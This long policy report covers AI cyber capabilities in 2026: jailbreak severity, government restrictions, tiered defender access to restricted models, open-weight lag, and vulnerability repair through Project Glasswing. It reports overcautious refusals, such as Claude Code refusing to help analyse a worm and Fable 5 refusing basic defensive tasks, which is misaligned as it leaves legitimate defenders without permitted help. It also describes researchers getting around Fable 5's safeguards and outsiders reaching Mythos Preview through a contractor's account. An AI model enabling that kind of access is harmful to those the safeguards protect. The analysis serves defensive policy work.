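Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This would help officials tell minor jailbreaks from emergencies, which they struggled to do in June 2026.

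### The June restrictions

Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 and its restricted model Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and originally went only to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

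The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified some vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work.

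The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. This made defenders' work harder and probably hindered attackers very little, since other models could do the same work.

On 26 June, news outlets reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the group had roughly 20 members and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model during the preview.

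How much control officials had over the list is less clear. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, and TechSpot (2026) also describes case-by-case approval. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. It also objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

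### OpenAI's Daybreak

Both companies now offer tiered access, in which verified defenders can use capabilities that other customers can't. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is open only to approved organisations, which need further approval for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

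When someone applies for extra access, OpenAI may ask about their organisation, security skills and planned work. It considers their identity, the risks and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Users must own the systems they work on or have explicit permission to test them. The extra access applies to a request only if the user switches it on.

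In OpenAI's tests, Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% under standard safeguards to 92% on tasks that required a proof of concept, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences. Completion reached 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside Blue's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%. Restrictions can evidently be fairly selective once the developer knows something about the user.

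Those figures are from September. By the end of November, Blue relaxed Astra's safeguards only for users in organisations that also had approval for Red, so the figures don't show what most Blue users could get from Astra at that point. Relaxed safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. A lone researcher with Blue had fewer restrictions on weaker models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards on the strongest ones.

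### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Before then, the Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. The expanded program has three tiers, which all include recent Mythos models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says existing Glasswing members will move to the highest tier.

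Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the main differences:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
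| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must show that they do security work. An established testing firm might show a recognised accreditation, while a company's own team needs proof of a security programme and of its testers' experience. The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and applicants must explain what they can't do in the tier below.

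A passport shows who someone is, and an accreditation shows that a firm has done legitimate work before, but neither shows what the next request will be for. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can check for misuse afterwards. It also prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

In April, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. By October, an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply for a newer Mythos model and expect an answer in two days. The researcher would have tighter restrictions than a Glasswing member. This wider access moves much of the burden from deciding who may use the model to controlling what each person does with it.

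### Access without direct use of the model

Some defenders have mediated access, meaning they get the results of a model's work but can't give it instructions. Anthropic permits two kinds, both of which need separate approval. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude and send the customer a finished report they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

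OpenAI likewise forbids ordinary Daybreak members to pass their access on to customers, and runs a partner programme for firms that want to serve customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building its cyber models into security companies' existing products and services. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that could offer the models this way.

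Mediated access suits a small hospital or town council that has no security team to pass a verification process or use the model well. It also limits what a dishonest customer can do, because a tool that only scans code and proposes patches will not plan an attack on request. But a list of unpatched flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the provider has to make sure that the customer is responsible for the system being scanned.

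### Objections from defenders

Security professionals complain most about refusals. The developer of AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code. The tool refused and referred the developer to the Cyber Verification Program. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, researchers called Fable 5's safeguards oversensitive and said that people had joked on launch day about its refusal to do basic defensive tasks. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Saebo and colleagues' finding that the most cautious models also refused many safe requests.

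Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a dangerous request, and a person who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any previous model so that it could release the model's other abilities to the public. This trade-off is reasonable for customers who want help with medicine or accounting, but poor for software maintainers, who may get most of the refusals and little of the benefit.

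Moussouris adds in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that verification won't solve the problem, because the organisations most in need of help will mostly never qualify for Mythos, while their flagged requests fall back to a weaker model. She wrote this before October, when Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals. Her objection still applies to the higher tiers, where a small team may lack the required certificates, background checks and security controls.

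Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that OpenAI also pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* says that after attacks on American water systems, the company offered affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in free credits. How many small organisations the pledge protects will depend on whether they have anyone to install the fixes.

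No company can promise continued access to defenders outside the United States if its own government can withdraw that access overnight. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the 150 or so organisations added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too. Ten days after the expansion, the export controls cut off foreign users of the new models, and when Anthropic restored Mythos 5, it started with US organisations. OpenAI says it plans to extend its support for infrastructure defenders to partner countries, but it cannot promise them continued access either.

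### When a trusted user is the problem

Verification doesn't help if an approved employee turns dishonest or a criminal steals the employee's login. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an early example in which members of an online chat group reached Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access. At the time, Anthropic was still limiting the model to a few dozen organisations, so approving only a small number of organisations is not enough to keep others out.

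OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its risk assessment, and individual Blue members must turn on stronger account security. Anthropic requires all participants to log in with more than one proof of identity and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will need a login method that resists phishing. The higher tiers also require devices and outbound connections that the organisation controls. These measures make a stolen password much less useful.

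They do less against an insider, who has a legitimate device and login. The limits on approved users reduce the number of people Anthropic has to trust, and retained data may show what an insider did. But applicants mostly vouch for their own security controls, and some organisations in the programme are exempt from having Anthropic retain their data. Those exemptions protect customers' secrets but make misuse harder to investigate.

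### Who chooses the defenders

Tiered access gives AI companies considerable influence over which organisations can fix their software first. Anthropic chose Glasswing's original members largely for the importance of their software, which makes sense if one patch to a popular product protects millions of people. But many of these members are among the world's richest companies, and they may have months to look for flaws using a tool that competitors outside the group can't buy.

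Letting the government decide creates similar problems if officials don't explain their choices. Roytburg and Nolan report criticism that the June restrictions amounted to an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lack of consistent rules and firm limits on state power.

Anthropic's October rules are better in one respect, because applicants can read the criteria and reapply after seven days. However, Anthropic also judges the second application, and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April, the company suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to host large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals. Neither Anthropic's programme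 nor the June restrictions offered an appeal to an outside judge.

### Acting against the attackers

A group banned from one company's model may continue its attacks with illicitly resold access or an open-weight model. Sharing information about the group can make a ban more useful, because other companies can look for the same group and police may be able to identify its members. In June, Anthropic promised to tell the US government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to pass on its threat intelligence before publishing it. It has not shown how many attacks such sharing prevents, which would be hard to count.

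Taking a tool offline has little effect once people have copies. ARTEX, for example, kept spreading after its removal from GitHub. Seizing a criminal group's servers is more disruptive, because it can interrupt attacks in progress and expose the group's records.

In the best-known recent case, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from other countries seized the servers of the ransomware operation LockBit in February 2024, and officers arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. Britain, the United States and Australia later imposed sanctions on the man they identified as its leader, which made it legally risky for victims to pay him. LockBit had a new website within a week of the seizure. Even so, Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 35% in 2024, from $1.25 billion in 2023.

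Police action probably contributed to that decline, but the totals can't show how much, because another large group collapsed after cheating its own partners and more victims were refusing to pay. The figures also predate the automated attacks of autumn 2026.

Arrests and sanctions can work whichever AI model the attacker uses, since people still choose the targets and collect the money. But AI may make them less effective by reducing the number of people an attack needs. Any member of a ten-person ransomware group might make a mistake or talk to the police, while one person running AI agents has no accomplices to inform on them. Groups working for a foreign state have the least to fear from arrest, because their own government is unlikely to hand them over.

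## How long upstream limits last as capabilities spread

A developer can restrict only its own model. Attackers who can't use that model may find an equally capable one elsewhere, or get hold of the restricted model itself. A restriction therefore only delays attackers, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

### How a restricted capability reaches attackers

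The fastest way around one company's limits is often another company's product. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, and the leading companies' models have remained close in capability since. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 in October on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. An attacker who switches products still faces the rival's safeguards, but these may be weaker. The number of possible rivals also grows as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

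A rival can copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers, which researchers call distillation. In 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks, since the copied answers may have been mostly about other subjects. This explanation is a guess, and it assumes the accusation is true. If it is right, safeguards also slow down copying, because a rival can't train on answers that the model refuses to give.

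Open-weight models usually arrive later, but nobody can withdraw them. The Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged in August that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

People the developer would reject or has already banned can get access immediately by paying to use someone else's account. Their requests still pass through the developer's classifiers, and the developer can close the account, so they normally get no more than an ordinary customer would. A verified defender's account is worth more to a buyer because it has fewer restrictions.

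Thieves may steal a model's weights, but weights can also leak without a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Anyone who obtains the weights of a leading model still needs powerful hardware to run it, but the cost of a given level of capability falls every year.

### How far behind open-weight models are

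Researchers have measured the open-weight route most closely. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used a general index and put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

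The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, which makes the lag about five months.

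| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | About 5 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because some measure general ability and others measure cyber skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, shorter than its later figure for cybersecurity. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out. But NIST reports that on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2 was instead stronger in cyber than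 in general ability. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, found that its general ability matched a US model from December 2025 and its cyber ability matched one from February 2026. A general index can therefore overstate or understate a model's cyber skill.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Barry's figure is also the lag on the day he calculated it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, closed models had reached a similar level only four or five months before. The lag at release measures how long attackers had to wait, while the later figure measures how far ahead closed models are now.

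The choice of tests also adds uncertainty. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may inflate open models' scores on those tests. AISI regards its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks cyber skill or just loses track of a long plan. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch AI's scores are based on only a few tests.

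All these comparisons use closed models that companies had announced or released. As Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Neither attackers nor most defenders benefit from a model that stays inside a company.

Mythos Preview gives a more direct measure of how long a capability stays restricted. Axios reports in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to match Mythos, which would put the delay at roughly five months. But GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, 160 to 165. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a safer candidate for the first match, and its weights appeared seven months after Anthropic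 announced Mythos Preview. With either model, the delay was near or below the bottom of Amodei's range.

### Falling costs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The decline is about 75-fold a year when a capability is new and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

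Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, so their figures may not carry over to hacking. In the Zero Energy hacking tests, the median successful attack cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. That is close to the drop expected at the 75-fold rate, but results from two models on one network aren't enough to establish a trend.

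Price matters most to attackers with many targets. In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than the others, but it may still be good value for an attacker looking for badly defended victims.

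Cheaper computing also gives developers and hosting companies fewer places where they could notice misuse. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Few criminals own a machine that can run it, and those who rent one leave account and payment records. Willison (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of GLM-5.2 on a general index in August. A powerful home computer can run a model of that size. The index doesn't measure how far Qwen would get on a cyber range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general performance of frontier models within a year.

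### The useful window

Defenders benefit fully from a delay only if they finish their repairs before it ends:

useful window = time until attackers have the capability − time defenders need to get fixes installed

The time defenders have before an open-weight model catches up and the time they need to fix the flaws both start on the day they first get the capability. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after seven months. If defenders need four months to find the flaws, write patches and install them, they finish with three months to spare. If they need nine, they finish two months late.

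The delay still helps the slower defenders, because it shortens their exposure from nine months to two. If defenders installed the patches at a steady rate over the nine months, 78% of systems would have them when attackers caught up.

Defenders have only until attackers can get the capability by the fastest available route. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards after one month, defenders with a four-month repair cycle finish three months late, even if open-weight models take seven months to catch up. A prudent defender would also plan for the shorter end of an uncertain estimate. With AISI's range of four to seven months, a four-month cycle might leave no spare time.

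Developers can lengthen the window by giving defenders access before everyone else, as Anthropic did in April, and defenders can lengthen it by repairing faster. A month saved on repairs widens the window as much as another month of delay, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI. But a new model can reveal more flaws before defenders have fixed the previous set. If a new model came out every three months and repairs took four, each round of repairs would begin before the previous one ended. Repair times vary widely between products and organisations, so a delay that is long enough for a browser can be far too short for a factory controller.

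### Does spread make limits futile?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that powerful offensive AI capabilities had already spread too far to contain. He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users.

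This is a good argument against relying on permanent limits, but a weak one against using limits to delay the spread of capabilities. When Uren wrote, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which on average reached step 11 of The Last Ones, a cyber range that Mythos Preview had already completed. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview still had at least two months before GLM-5.3, and more than four before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

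Less capable attackers may need longer still. They have to find somewhere to run an open-weight model and connect it to software that can carry out an attack. Free frameworks such as ARTEX have made connecting the model much easier, so the extra delay may now be only weeks. The NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, soon after both ARTEX and GLM-5.3 appeared.

Limits on frontier models probably give the most time to well-defended organisations and the least to those with the worst security. In AISI's December tests, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest range. An organisation whose defences would stop both models has longer to prepare than the average lag implies. A town council running software with a well-known flaw gains no time, because older models can already exploit the flaw.

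The best closed models also keep improving. GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind them on Epoch AI's index in October, even though it had nearly caught up with those of April. As long as a gap remains, defenders with the newest models can look for flaws that open-weight models would miss. But attackers keep the capabilities they already have. AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable, so the threat can grow even if the gap stays the same.

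Lambert questions whether the delay prevented much harm. In early autumn, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He expected a leak to have caused more attacks, but not a new order of risk. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities, he was less confident but still largely stood by his view, noting that an attacker who has an exploit must also get it to a victim. However, GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to fix flaws. The lack of a disaster in September is therefore poor evidence about what an April leak would have done, and may be partly due to the delay.

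Publishing weights is also a much harder mistake to correct than withholding them. A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which are often weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI. Withholding weights can also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its systems. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

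In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios. American rules could cover Amazon's Ergo, but the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could keep publishing them.

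## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Delaying attackers' access to a capable model protects people only if someone repairs the software in the meantime. A repair involves several steps, usually taken by people in different organisations. AI has so far sped up the first step, finding the flaw, far more than the others.

### From discovery to installation

After a person or a model finds a suspected flaw, someone has to validate it by reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is and checking whether anyone has already fixed it. The finder then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Finally, users have to install that version, which can take a long time when the flawed code is inside other products. The file-transfer library behind curl, for example, has an estimated thirty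 billion installations, including in cars, televisions and medical devices.

The slowest step in finding and fixing flaws limits how many get fixed. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports a week and its maintainers can fix ten. If AI doubles the number of reports, the maintainers still fix ten, and the queue grows by 190 a week instead of 90. Better discovery may, however, help them choose more dangerous flaws to fix.

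Releasing a patch also creates a risk for everyone who has not installed it, because the change shows attackers where the flaw was. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. But exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

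The software industry tries to manage this risk by delaying publication of a flaw's details. By convention, whoever finds the flaw waits 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to update, but it is less effective for open-source software, where anyone can read the code and see what a patch changed.

### What Project Glasswing has repaired

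Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of whether AI discovery leads to repairs. A month after it began, Anthropic wrote that progress no longer depended on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. The company's public dashboard supports this. For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to 2 November:

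| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the reported findings, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the outside firms' review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked to see every finding. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and most of the 37,966 findings are still waiting for it. But maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws they already know about. If Anthropic reviewed the remaining findings, most would probably then wait for maintainers to patch them.

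The security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 7,349 findings made public and only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked just 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability intelligence, and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the post ends by advertising the company's products. Cornelißen checked the figures against Anthropic's and found them accurate, but disagreed with some of VulnCheck's interpretations.

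The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, and counts only entries marked "fixed". The 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, and it rose much faster. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, so maintainers had patched about 208 more by November. Repairs continued, but Anthropic was still adding about 57 findings for every new patch.

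Until the disclosure period ends, most of the 7,349 public entries show little more than a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint of the full report. Outsiders can't judge a finding until Anthropic publishes the report, but they can then check that it matches the hash and that the company did not rewrite it after posting the hash. This partly answers the security writer Bruce Schneier, who complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

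VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that Claude models found more than once, so the 37,966 findings overstate the number of distinct flaws. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but under Anthropic's definition they provide no evidence about what other people found.

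The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as real, but this figure also needs careful interpretation. The firms reviewed only about one finding in six and gave priority to those that looked most serious, so the rate may not apply to the rest. They also count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. The rate therefore measures how often the models correctly identify a flaw, whether or not it needs urgent repair.

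The dashboard leaves out what Glasswing's partners found and fixed privately in their own products. After one month, Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain open, so outsiders cannot calculate an overall repair rate. The rate is probably higher than the dashboard's, because a company can assign paid staff to its own code. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product using the weaker Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

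Anthropic had not answered VulnCheck's criticism when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported it on 11 November. In May, the company had given three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, it was missing some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and the people who fix flaws were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported vulnerabilities on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, most would still be open more than five months later, although some are probably duplicates.

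### The work left to maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a report that takes a model minutes to write can take them hours to check. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate. He stopped paying rewards for security reports. The invented reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Stenberg now describes the problem as "high volume, high quality", which he finds harder to handle because the team can't ignore reports that are usually correct.

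In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company could not review its findings fast enough. The curl project joined and received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. When VulnCheck wrote about the reports a few days later, curl had published 34, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

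Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the later verdict on all 45 reports. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the weakness it reported. So 41 of the 45 were useful as bug reports, but only five were useful as vulnerability reports, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's high rate of "real" findings and curl's high rate of rejection can therefore both be accurate.

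Averages can also hide the most important finding. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Stenberg writes in *A UAF turned RCE* that the team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. That report probably helped curl's users more than all 45 in November. It also shows that even an urgent fix in a well-run project can take weeks to reach a release.

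Because of the volume, curl has since 26 October asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before the patched version comes out. Stenberg considers this risk unfortunate but unavoidable, and keeps reports of serious flaws private.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The company recommends OSS Scanner only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many that need help. Checking findings before reporting them is slower but seems to lead to more repairs. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that verifies every finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws. He has an interest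 in promoting this approach, and nobody knows whether it would work for thousands of projects.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source programs, tried to reduce the burden before scanning began by inviting projects to write threat models. These describe what the software must protect, whom it trusts and which problems are someone else's responsibility. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that Mythos 5 then scanned 230 repositories in three days in August. Using a threat model cut the cost of a scan by about a fifth, because Mythos 5 did less work rediscovering deliberate design choices. Each critical finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. The foundation reports few false positives from the scans, which Anthropic donated, but has not published how many flaws its projects fixed.

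### Deciding what to fix first

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, a share that has stayed roughly constant.

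No organisation can fix every flaw at once, and it probably doesn't need to, because attackers exploit only 1.4% of recorded flaws. If a company's software has 1,000 recorded flaws and they are typical, attackers are exploiting about 14 of them. Patching those 14 this week would do more good than patching 100 chosen at random. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled while the exploited share has stayed the same, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before.

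Nobody knows in advance which flaws will be in the 1.4%. Severity ratings help less than they should in deciding which flaws to fix first, because AI models exaggerate severity and put too many flaws in the top categories. In the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is the best reason to fix it immediately. After that, the order of fixes should depend on how people use the software. A moderate flaw in a program anyone on the internet can reach may deserve attention before a severe one in a feature the organisation has switched off. Apache orders its reports by what matters most in real use instead of by severity alone.

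Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. At the general rate of exploitation, the number would be about six. VulnCheck takes the low figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That is possible, but a programme that finds and fixes flaws before attackers use them should also produce a low figure. Many of these vulnerabilities are also recent, so attackers have had little time to use them.

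### Does more discovery help attackers or defenders?

Attackers can use the same kinds of models to look for the same flaws, so better discovery could help either side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the result can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

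A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, attackers have a probability a of finding each one, and defenders have a probability d of finding and fixing it first. If the two searches are independent, then

flaws open to attackers = n × a × (1 − d)

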